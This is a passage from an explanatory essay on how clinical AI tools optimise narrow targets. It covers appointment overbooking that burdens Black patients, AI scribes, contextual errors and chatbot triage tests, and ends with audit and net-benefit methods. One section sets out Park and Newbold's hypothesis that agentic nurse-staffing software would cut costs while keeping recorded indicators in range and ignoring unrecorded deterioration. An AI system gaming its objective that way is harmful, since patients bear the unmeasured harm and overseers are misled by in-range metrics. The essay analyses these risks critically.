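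The hospital was right to care about length of stay, and the model may have predicted it well. The mistake was to assume that a case manager could do the most for patients with the shortest predicted stays.

### Why unreliable patients get the worst appointments

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many of them overbook, giving two patients the same slot in the hope that one will not come. If both arrive, one has to wait and the delay can affect everyone after them. Newer scheduling systems use machine learning to predict each patient's chance of attending, then choose the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, describe this cost as a weighted sum, which can be written as

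$$\text{schedule cost} = \alpha \sum_i W_i + \beta I + \gamma O$$

Here $W_i$ is how long patient $i$ waits, $I$ is the time the doctor spends idle, $O$ is the doctor's overtime, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each matters. The objective includes patients' waiting only as a total, so ten patients waiting six minutes each count the same as one patient waiting an hour.

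*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Patients A and B are likely to attend, while C, D and E are less likely. The best schedule sees A first, double-books D and E in the next slot, and puts C third and B last. A never waits, and B waits only if C, D and E all turn up.

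An example with invented probabilities shows why the system selects this schedule. Suppose A and B each have a 90% chance of coming and the others 50%, everyone who comes is on time, and every visit lasts exactly 30 minutes. In the alternative schedule in the table, C is booked first, A and B are double-booked next, and D and E follow.

| Expected minutes per session | D and E share a slot | A and B share a slot |
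|---|---|---|
| Total waiting by patients | 14.6 | 42.5 |
| Doctor's idle time | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| Doctor's overtime | 3.4 | 6.1 |

The first schedule is better on all three measures, so it scores best however they are weighted. The chance that D and E both come is only 25%, whereas the chance that A and B both come is 81%. But under the first schedule, C, D and E each wait an average of 7.5 minutes when they come, while B waits 3.75 minutes and A doesn't wait. Patients who overcome whatever usually keeps them away still get a worse slot, because the model gave them a lower probability of attending.

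In the United States, these patients are disproportionately Black. In an article by Jercich on the study, Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, gives transport problems as an example of why. The study used about 40,000 appointments at a large East Coast outpatient clinic, where Black patients were more likely to miss visits. On these data, state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

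Shanklin and colleagues report the effects of changing either the predictions or the objective. The last column shows how much worse each schedule was than the standard one, measured by the original schedule cost.

| Change | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of attending | None | 14% |
| Predict without socioeconomic details such as zip code or employment | 10% | 4% |
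| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Leaving out socioeconomic details did not close the gap because a patient's record of missed visits still correlates with race. In an earlier article about discrimination by AI in a commercial health record, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, objected to no-show predictions that use ethnicity, financial class, religion or body mass index, according to HealthLeaders. A vendor could remove all of these and still give Black patients worse appointment slots.

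The last change in the table keeps the same predictions but replaces the total waiting time in the formula with the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. A schedule that puts most of one group into the double-booked slots then scores poorly, so the software looks for one that spreads those slots more evenly. The 1% loss suggests that many schedules are almost equally efficient, and that the original objective did not favour the fairer ones. But the result comes from a single clinic, and the loss could be larger where attendance differs more between groups.

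This method requires the software to use patients' race, which some clinics will be reluctant to allow. Shanklin and colleagues think American law is less likely to prohibit this in scheduling than in diagnosis, but acknowledge that the law on such uses of AI is unsettled. They also argue that ignoring race preserves the disparity. The version that protects the individuals expected to wait longest does not use race, but it raises legal questions too, partly because other details can act as proxies for race. It also worked slightly worse, cutting the gap from about 30% to 8%.

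When patients who often miss appointments are given the worse slots, the delay falls only on those who come, because those who stay away do not sit in the waiting room. This weakens the argument that these patients should accept worse slots because their absences burden everybody else. The delay may also make the prediction come true. Shanklin and colleagues warn that patients who have bad experiences may stop seeking care, which would lower their predicted chance of attending next time.

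A clinic can instead use the prediction to help people attend. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, staff phoned patients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss a visit and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who described a problem. Case Western Reserve University reports that the no-show rate among Black patients who received a call was 36% lower than among Black patients who did not. Staff could not call everyone, and the researchers worried that calling patients who already had good access would widen the gap between them and other patients. Calls take more staff time than double-booking, but a mistaken prediction leads only to an unnecessary phone call.

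### Cutting nursing costs within recorded limits

In an editorial, Park and Newbold raise concerns about software that would decide how many nurses a ward needs. They present their main claims as hypotheses about a risk that nobody has yet observed in nursing at scale. The software would be "agentic", meaning that it would receive an objective and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Most clinical AI instead follows a fixed procedure or advises somebody who then acts.

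Suppose a hospital tells such a system to cut the cost of evening staff while keeping its recorded safety indicators within an acceptable range. If $s$ is a staffing plan, $L(s)$ its labour cost and $R_j(s)$ the level of recorded harm on indicator $j$, the system's task is

$$\min_s L(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_j(s) \leq c_j \text{ for every } j$$

where $c_j$ is the highest level the hospital will accept. Harm that no indicator records does not appear in this problem, so the system will accept any amount of it to save money. Even recorded harm has no cost until it reaches the limit.

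For example, an elderly man might become slightly confused one evening, several hours before his pulse or blood pressure changes. A nurse with time to talk to him might notice. If the system has cut the evening shift to the minimum needed for scheduled observations, the nurses may record normal readings on time and miss his confusion. The indicators would stay within range until he was much more ill, and perhaps afterwards if nobody traced the delay to staffing.

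Park and Newbold also explain why the usual safeguard, a minimum ratio of nurses to patients, might not prevent this. A ratio of one nurse to four patients limits how many people one nurse's mistake can reach, and a colleague may catch it. Software that serves a whole hospital could make the same mistake for every patient. If 25 nurses care for four patients each, and each nurse has a 1% chance per shift of a lapse that affects all four, an average of one patient is affected per shift. If a single system replaced their judgement and had a 0.5% chance per shift of failing for all 100 patients, the average would fall to half a patient. But roughly once in every 200 shifts, all 100 would be affected together, and the hospital might no longer have enough nurses to respond.

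The work can also change while the ratio stays the same. Software tends to take over tasks that are easy to define and record, but much of nursing is coordinating care between those tasks. A ward could report a lower workload while becoming worse at noticing when patients deteriorate.

There is some evidence about what staffing tools aim for, but not about the harm they may do. Park and Newbold cite a study of prediction-driven staffing in a large emergency department that mainly found a lower hourly cost of nursing, without measurable harm to throughput, the rate at which patients move through the department. They consider the study careful and do not suggest that anyone was hurt. But throughput would not necessarily show whether nurses had less time to notice a patient in the waiting room getting worse.

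The editorial gives several reasons to doubt its own argument. Linda Aiken, a leading researcher on nurse staffing, said in 2018 that every technology introduced so far had required more nursing work, and the same may be true of AI. Most AI systems still do narrow tasks under human supervision. AI monitoring could also detect deterioration earlier than an overstretched nurse would. Park and Newbold reply that supervision works only if somebody has the time and authority to do it, and that regulations for medical devices often do not cover scheduling software. They would consider their concern about coordination mistaken if workload fell after a hospital adopted such tools, without more missed care or slower responses to deterioration.

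### Where the minutes saved by AI scribes go

Hospitals often buy AI scribes to save clinicians' time. The software listens to a visit and drafts the medical note, which the clinician should check before signing. Less typing is a benefit in itself if it lets a tired doctor finish work at a reasonable hour. It may also help the patient, because the doctor isn't looking at a screen while they talk.

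Suppose a scribe saves a doctor three minutes on each of 16 visits, or 48 minutes a day. The doctor could spend three more minutes with each patient, go home earlier or see two more people from the waiting list. The time spent on notes falls by 48 minutes in all three cases, so that figure alone cannot show whether patients received any of the saved time. Lower burnout would be a real gain for clinicians, but it would not show this either. A trial would also need to record the length of visits, the number of patients seen and how long others waited for an appointment.

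Measuring time spent on notes can also reward careless checking. If a note takes five minutes to write, and an AI draft of it takes three minutes to check properly or one minute to skim, skimming raises the recorded saving from two minutes to four. Suppose the draft leaves out a patient's remark that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. A doctor who misses the omission looks more efficient than one who finds and corrects it, and the next doctor to read the note may assume the patient still takes the drug.

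In the United States, payment for a visit can depend on the complexity of the care documented in the note. A scribe that records more detail could correct past underbilling, or it could make routine visits look more complicated than they were. Either could raise revenue without improving the patient's care. An auditor would have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits to determine which had happened.

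Park and Newbold point out that hospitals usually record documentation software as a technology purchase rather than a change in how clinical staff spend their time. They recommend measuring how long each task takes before and after the software arrives, because nobody can reconstruct the baseline later. For nursing, they also recommend reporting missed care alongside workload.

The choice of outcome also affects broader claims that AI works. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of many kinds of health AI and classed 40 (74%) as positive, based largely on each trial's own main outcome. That outcome could be clinical, such as symptoms or deaths, or organisational, such as decision time or cost. A trial designed to save staff time can therefore count as positive without showing that patients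 were better off.

Saving time can be worthwhile even without a measurable improvement in health. A patient who has the right help in place benefits from going home a day earlier, and another patient can use the bed. A hospital can check for both benefits by tracking whether the first patient had to come back and whether the second got a bed sooner.

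## Patient circumstances that the system does not take into account

A tool that predicts discharge dates may have no data on whether the patient has help at home. Such gaps can lead to contextual errors, which are plans that suit the disease but not the person. Saul Weiner, a doctor who has led much of the research on these errors, gives an example in UIC Today's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*. A diabetic patient's blood sugar is out of control, so the doctor increases the medication. The plan "looks good on paper", but it won't work if the patient has lost their insurance and can't afford the drug, or no longer understands how to take it.

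Suppose that Rosa has a prescription for 40 units of insulin a day. Since losing her insurance, she has injected only 20 to make it last, and her blood sugar has risen. Software that uses only her prescription and blood tests recommends 50 units. Rosa needs insulin she can afford, so a larger prescription doesn't help her. It could also harm her if she is later admitted to hospital, because nurses may give her the full 50 units, which could push her blood sugar dangerously low.

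Rosa's lack of money is a circumstance, whereas a dislike of injections would be a preference, which belongs with the question of how patients value different outcomes. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of medical specialists, found that many of them struggled to distinguish circumstances from preferences. A doctor who thinks Rosa is choosing to skip doses will probably try to persuade her to take them, which would not help her pay for them.

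### Unrecorded, unused or given the wrong weight

Perhaps nobody recorded Rosa's problem. She may be embarrassed to mention it, and a busy doctor may not ask. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* cites research showing that clinicians often don't assess how well patients function in daily life, or assess it without writing it down. It also describes a patient whose blood sugar is rising because their carer is ill, a cause that no blood test will reveal.

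The information may instead be recorded but not given to the software. A pharmacy's records might show that Rosa collects a 30-day supply of insulin every 60 days, while the model receives only her prescriptions and test results.

Software can also take a fact into account but give it the wrong weight. It might mention the cost of insulin and still recommend 50 units, because doctors in its training data usually responded to high readings by raising the dose.

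These failures need different remedies. If a fact about the patient was never recorded, someone has to ask about it. If it was recorded but not given to the model, developers have to add it to the inputs. If the model gives it the wrong weight, they have to change how the model is trained or instructed. Giving a model more of the patient's record therefore solves only part of the problem.

### How often doctors miss context

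Doctors also make contextual errors, and Weiner and colleagues measured how often by sending them actors posing as patients. The actors made 399 visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee between April 2007 and April 2009 (Moyer, 2010). The internists had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors (Medical Xpress, 2010).

The researchers wrote four cases. In every visit, the actor dropped one hint of a medical complication and one of a problem in the patient's life, such as trouble paying for treatment. If the doctor followed up, the hint could turn out to be harmless or reveal something that ought to change the plan, depending on which version of the case the actor was playing.

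| What the hints would reveal | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| No complication | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A complication in the patient's circumstances | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the contextual ones, but failing to ask explains only some of the errors. In the uncomplicated visits, 73% were error-free. If doctors had done as well whenever they asked about the patient's circumstances, about 37% of all contextually complicated visits would have been error-free (0.51 × 0.73). The actual figure was 22%, which suggests that some doctors learned about the problem and still chose the wrong plan.

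The percentages are not error rates for ordinary practice, because there were only four cases and the researchers designed every visit to give the doctor a chance to go wrong. The visits also took place nearly twenty years ago. Even so, the doctors did not always ask about patients' circumstances, so software shouldn't be compared with a doctor who always does.

Contextual errors are also expensive. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, internists who overlooked the contextual clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median excess cost of $231 a visit. Weiner (2013) adds that the average contextual error cost more than the average failure to follow research evidence. Yet the usual quality measures don't detect these errors. A doctor who raised Rosa's dose could score well on a measure of whether doctors respond to high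 blood sugar.

### Models that adjust to the setting

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of contextual error to AI. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. It is a perspective article that sets out a research programme and reports no trial.

Developers usually train a large model on general data, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. The model works well if the hospital using it resembles the one that supplied the examples. Hospitals can fine-tune it again for each new setting, but Li and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for every combination of disease, clinic and patient. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning during use, without retraining. If a question lacks necessary information, today's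 models tend to fill the gap with general knowledge from their training. A context-switching model would detect the gap and prompt the user for the missing information. It would also work with whatever data a clinic has, and take account of local disease rates and services.

In one example, Li and colleagues describe a patient who arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms, often misses check-ups and has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. A reminder to book the appointment would be a contextual error if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or can't take time off work. They suggest giving the patient a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and shares the conversations with the medical team.

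The analysis of the problem is better than the proposed solution. A chatbot might alert the team if the patient gets worse, but it can't examine a tumour or give chemotherapy, so the patient still has to reach the specialist. The clinics in Cleveland addressed that obstacle directly by phoning patients and offering them transport.

Li and colleagues' examples also raise the question of which circumstances should change a model's output. They want a model to recommend a hospital stay when a patient would struggle to get follow-up care as an outpatient, but they also warn against giving patients with similar health different scores because of where they live. Both positions are reasonable, but in either case the model could be responding to the patient's postcode. Whether it is justified to treat patients from remote areas differently depends on whether they do better in hospital than at home.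 As with asthma and pneumonia, past records may not show this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that context switching could reinforce inequities if the data are biased.

### When patients leave out information

Chatbots based on large language models can already ask questions, and they accept any circumstance a person types in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with ordinary users. The study randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were happening to them, then named the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of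 the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Chose the right action, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
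| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were even worse, with fewer than 34.5% including a relevant condition, whichever model they used. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct.

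The missing facts were mostly symptoms, not circumstances such as money or transport. The participants had the whole story in front of them and no reason to be embarrassed, so real patients might leave out even more, though somebody who is really ill may try harder. The models are also several generations old. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response to an earlier study, apparently this one. OpenAI said the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems.

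The usual substitutes for testing with people, exam-style questions and simulated patients, did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam-style questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Language models playing patients got better results than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Simulated patients are cheap and popular in this field, so there is reason for caution about many of the newer results.

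### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on January 7, 2026. It developed the tool alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI, which includes questions about emergency triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an independent test of the tool, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

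The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each version under 16 conditions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as a lack of insurance or transport. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

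Most news coverage focused on the finding that in 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%), the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. These 64 responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool made no errors of this kind in 128 responses. The error rate across all six illnesses would be 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

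In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing. It then gave this sign too little weight, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Barriers to care had no significant effect on the level of urgency, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. This may well be the right behaviour, since having no car doesn't make an asthma attack less dangerous. But a patient without a car may need an ambulance, and one without insurance may need to hear that an emergency department will treat them anyway. A test that records only the level of urgency would give good and bad advice on these points the same score, so it can't detect the kind of error Weiner studied.

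In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends increased shifts in the recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the recommendations that shifted after reassurance stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Some shift may be justified, because a relative's opinion can be useful information.

### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over the test

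When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Digital Health Insights reports that the company welcomed the research but objected that people are meant to use the tool in a conversation, adding details in response to follow-up questions, rather than relying on a single prompt.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports part of this objection. The prompt required the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The paper also cites research on other models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. In these models, activity patterns linked to medical concepts appeared while the model processed the patient's story, but not when it chose a letter. A forced choice may therefore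 lose information that a written answer would have used, although this research doesn't show what happened inside ChatGPT Health.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that the tool is unlikely to do better in practice, because their cases gave it clear and complete information, which real users often fail to provide. This prediction is plausible, but follow-up questions could bring out a decisive fact, and a written answer could include a warning to go to hospital if the breathing gets worse. The test can't show how often ChatGPT Health would have asked such questions, because the researchers had told it not to.

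Other research suggests that language models are weak at asking questions. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a 2025 study by Johri and colleagues in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, deal with incomplete information or revise their decisions as new details emerged.

Tests of newer models have found lower rates of dangerous delay, though they used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 responses to high-risk questions. The recommended care was not urgent enough in 8% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. With so few responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

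*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set its safety limits in advance. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), above the 5% limit, although it easily met its limit for excessive caution. The encounters were simulated, so the rate with real patients could be higher.

A chatbot could protect patients by saying when it is unsure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked 15 chatbots for a confidence rating with each recommendation on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 responses that underestimated an emergency. The prompts contained every fact needed for the right answer, so missing information was no reason for lower confidence, but a rating that is almost always high can't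 help a patient recognise bad advice.

### Why more of the record can make advice worse

An obvious remedy is to give the software the patient's whole record. The ChatGPT Health test provides some evidence for this, because adding objective findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the benefit was in non-urgent cases, where the share of responses recommending too much care fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. In emergencies, the share of responses that were not urgent enough rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

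The extra data did the most harm in a case about suicide. A 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal results from routine blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide. This was a single case, but the banner was also unreliable in five other cases, where it appeared in only 4 of 14 versions.

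Real records contain more distracting material than one set of blood tests. Imperial College London's *Relevance Over Recall* summarises an article arguing that clinicians constantly reinterpret the past and set aside what no longer matters, whereas many AI systems treat all historical data as equally meaningful. These systems can therefore repeat a stigmatising label or a diagnosis that clinicians have since ruled out. If a doctor once described Rosa as "non-compliant", a summary that repeats the word may make the next doctor less likely to ask about money. The article doesn't measure how often AI systems repeat such material.

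Repetition can make the problem worse, because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and a mention of it in the notes doubles the odds. One mention raises the chance to 18%. If the same sentence is then copied into four more notes, the chance is still 18%, but software that treats each mention as separate evidence doubles the odds five times and calculates a chance of 78%.

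Some entries in medical records are false. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research using undercover actors as patients, in which nearly a third of the physical examination steps that doctors recorded had not taken place. A model cannot determine from the entry "lungs clear" whether anyone listened to the patient's lungs.

Deleting old information is also unsafe, because a severe reaction to penicillin still matters thirty years later. Last month's suspected pneumonia may already be irrelevant. Imperial College London's summary recommends prioritising information that is recent, clinically relevant and reaffirmed. Age alone would be a poor guide to relevance, so software has to judge what each entry means for the present decision. It needs the same skill to weigh a patient's circumstances correctly. Extra inputs can also worsen the predictions of a model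 trained on the wrong target, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved for risk scores.

### What software could catch that doctors miss

Doctors in Weiner's study failed to follow up about half of the contextual hints. Software could ask every patient whether they can afford their medicine, get to the clinic and manage at home, without using appointment time. It could also check a long record for clues a doctor has no time to look for, such as Rosa's late refills. An AI scribe might record a remark about a lost job that the doctor would have left out of the note.

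Some evidence suggests that conversation helps. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* compared triage with and without a dialogue between patient and clinician. With the dialogue, the model assigned too low an urgency level to 5.5% of high-urgency patients, compared with 68.5% without it. However, the dialogues were synthetic, and an artificial patient may state a warning sign more plainly than a frightened person would. The model also received the dialogue ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have asked the right questions.

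The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments in which software conducts the interview. In one from 2026, actors playing patients consulted either an AI system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or one of 19 primary care doctors, and could share skin photographs, heart recordings and clinical documents. The AI included the right diagnosis in its top three suggestions 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the doctors. All consultations took place by text chat, so the doctors couldn't examine patients or pick up cues such as tone of voice. These figures also cover only diagnosis, and an AI system that correctly identifies Rosa's diabetes may still miss the reason she isn't taking enough insulin.

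Sumant Ranji, a specialist in diagnostic safety at the University of California, San Francisco, is less favourable in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He thinks that language models do well with a tidy case summary but may be unsafe with incomplete information, and that clinicians are currently better at real-world triage. Neither of the studies he discusses, by Bean's team and Ramaswamy's, compared chatbots with clinicians interviewing the same patients. Clinicians are trained to draw out a muddled story, but Weiner's results suggest that they often don't use that training to learn about a patient's circumstances. Many people also turn to a chatbot when no clinician is available. Roughly 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Digital Health Insights.

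Even good advice may not lead to care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no reports of serious adverse events caused by AI triage. But in one study it covers, 53% of patients the software triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or disagreed with the advice, and others may have had no way to get there.

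*Designing clinical AI for patient-centered support beyond the visit* (Khairat and Safran, 2026) argues that developers have concentrated on the visit, while many costly failures happen afterwards. About 20% of patients do not fill a new prescription for a chronic disease within 30 days. Khairat and Safran want every step of a care plan to have a named person responsible, a way to confirm that it happened and a rule for what to do if it didn't. In their hypothetical example, a man with bowel cancer who lives two hours from his clinic starts chemotherapy. When he hasn't logged any symptoms by hour 36, the software alerts a nurse, who calls and discovers that nausea is stopping him from taking his medicine.

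In this design, a missed step prompts somebody to ask why, so the relevant circumstance doesn't have to be in the record already. Khairat and Safran cite randomised trials that support parts of this design, in which cancer programmes combining digital monitoring with follow-up by nurses reduced the use of acute care. No published study has tested the whole design, and American insurers do not consistently pay for the follow-up work it requires.

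## How trials and audits can show that a target is too narrow

A hospital can start checking whether a tool's target is too narrow before the tool affects any patient, by using old records and asking the vendor a few questions. Other faults appear only when staff act on the tool's output, so finding them requires a trial.

### Auditing the target

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) set out an audit based on their work with dozens of organisations. A hospital first lists its algorithms, including anything that gives a decision-maker a number, from a simple mortality score to a neural network. For each one, it writes down the construct (the playbook's "ideal target") and the proxy (the "actual target").

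Staff may not know what the proxy is. In the playbook's example, the head of a population health team says that a tool predicts "risk", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical costs. The auditor then asks which decision the tool informs, because the construct depends on the decision. The playbook gives several examples of a mismatch:

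| Tool | Construct | Proxy | Why they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| Mobility score used in planning discharge | Whether the patient can live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same limitation is harder to live with on a low income |
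| No-show prediction | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to attending |

Next, the auditor ranks past patients by score, divides them into bands and plots each group's average level of the construct in each band. At a given score, average need should be the same in every group. This comparison exposed the bias in the cost algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating it with several measures, since no single record captures need. A Brookings article notes that the audit requires only the scores, so a vendor doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

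The decision also determines which errors matter most. At one academic medical centre, the playbook's team audited the triage index that nearly every American emergency department uses. The team concentrated on missed emergencies because they can kill, whereas a quick first assessment uses few resources. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index identified these conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients, though the playbook gives no figures.

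Comparing groups can't detect a target that is equally wrong for everybody. If a tool ranks candidates for surgery by predicted survival and ignores independence, a chart of survival against score may show the same line for every group. The hospital would also have to plot the missing outcome against the score, using a measure such as the share of patients living at home six months after surgery. A flat line would mean that the score doesn't predict that outcome.

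### Testing for outcomes the score should not track

A score may predict its intended outcome reasonably well but predict something else even better. Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for this in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, is the requirement that a measure not capture things it isn't meant to measure. For instance, a tool for diagnosing depression should not mainly identify people with chronic pain, who may need different treatment.

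The hospital chooses an outcome that the score should predict and one that it should not, both with yes-or-no answers. Using a separate sample of patients, it recalibrates the score for each outcome. It then calculates a loss for every patient, which is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from what happened. If $L_I$ is the loss on the intended outcome and $L_W$ the loss on the wrong one, the test starts by assuming that

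$$E[L_W] \leq E[L_I]$$

The test starts from the assumption that the score predicts the wrong outcome at least as well as the intended one. The score passes only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. If there are several acceptable proxies for the construct, the test ranks each person's losses across the outcomes and checks whether the wrong outcome tends to rank worst.

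Coston's examples come from law school admissions and criminal justice rather than hospitals. One model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict which students would earn above-median first-year grades. It passed the test for gender but failed for race. For 91% of students, it predicted race better than it predicted first-year grades, overall grades or passing the bar exam. A version trained to conceal race also failed the test for race.

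Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the test rules out only the wrong outcomes included in it, and the intended outcome may itself be a poor proxy. In Coston's example, a score might predict re-arrest better than it predicts age or race, and so pass, even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

The test is also weak when some outcomes are much rarer than others, as they are in hospitals. Recalibration, which Coston presents as the remedy, only partly solves this problem. After recalibration, a score containing no information gives every patient the average rate of the outcome. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, this score has an average logarithmic loss of 0.25 on sepsis, compared with 0.69 on an outcome that half of patients have. With enough patients, it would therefore pass the test as a predictor of sepsis.

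The law school result has the same complication, because 93% of the students were White, so even a useless score would have a low loss on race. AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the model's AUROC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about race remains. A hospital using the test should also check, for each outcome, how much better the score does than a useless one.

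Generative models of health records simulate possible futures for a patient. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the predicted risk is 60%. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) recommends testing whether such models rely on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's medical condition.

### Choosing between two models by net benefit

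Once a hospital is satisfied with the label, it can ask whether acting on the score does more good than harm. Net benefit answers this for a given threshold $p$: it is the share of patients correctly flagged, minus the share wrongly flagged multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. The model with the better AUROC can have the lower net benefit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will return to hospital, and that two models each sort patients into two groups:

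- Model A puts 500 patients at 19% risk, of whom 95 return, and 500 at 1%, of whom five return.
- Model B puts 80 patients at 50% risk, of whom 40 return, and 920 at about 6.5%, of whom 60 return.

Both models are perfectly calibrated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Patients flagged at a 20% threshold | 0 | 80 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0 | 0.030 |
| Patients flagged at a 10% threshold | 500 | 80 |
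| Net benefit at 10% | 0.050 | 0.036 |

If nurses visit patients whose predicted risk is at least 20%, Model A is useless because it puts no one above the threshold. Model B sends nurses to 40 patients who would have returned and 40 who would not. At this threshold, a needless visit subtracts a quarter of what a useful visit adds, so Model B's net benefit is (40 − 0.25 × 40)/1,000, or 0.03. Model A becomes the better choice if the hospital has enough nurses to use a 10% threshold.

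Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It* that a better probability estimate is irrelevant if it doesn't change what anyone does. A model's AUROC can improve while nearly every patient stays on the same side of the decision threshold.

Any fault in the label also affects net benefit, but a hospital can recalculate net benefit with a better label. Suppose a nurse's visit could prevent only 10 of the 40 returns that Model B flags. If the hospital still accepts four needless visits for each useful one, the net benefit at the 20% threshold becomes (10 − 0.25 × 70)/1,000 = −0.0075, so visiting nobody would be better.

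### What trials of clinical AI have measured

Estimating how many returns a visit prevents requires a trial. Monitoring the model's accuracy after deployment cannot replace one, because accuracy can rise while the tool harms patients.

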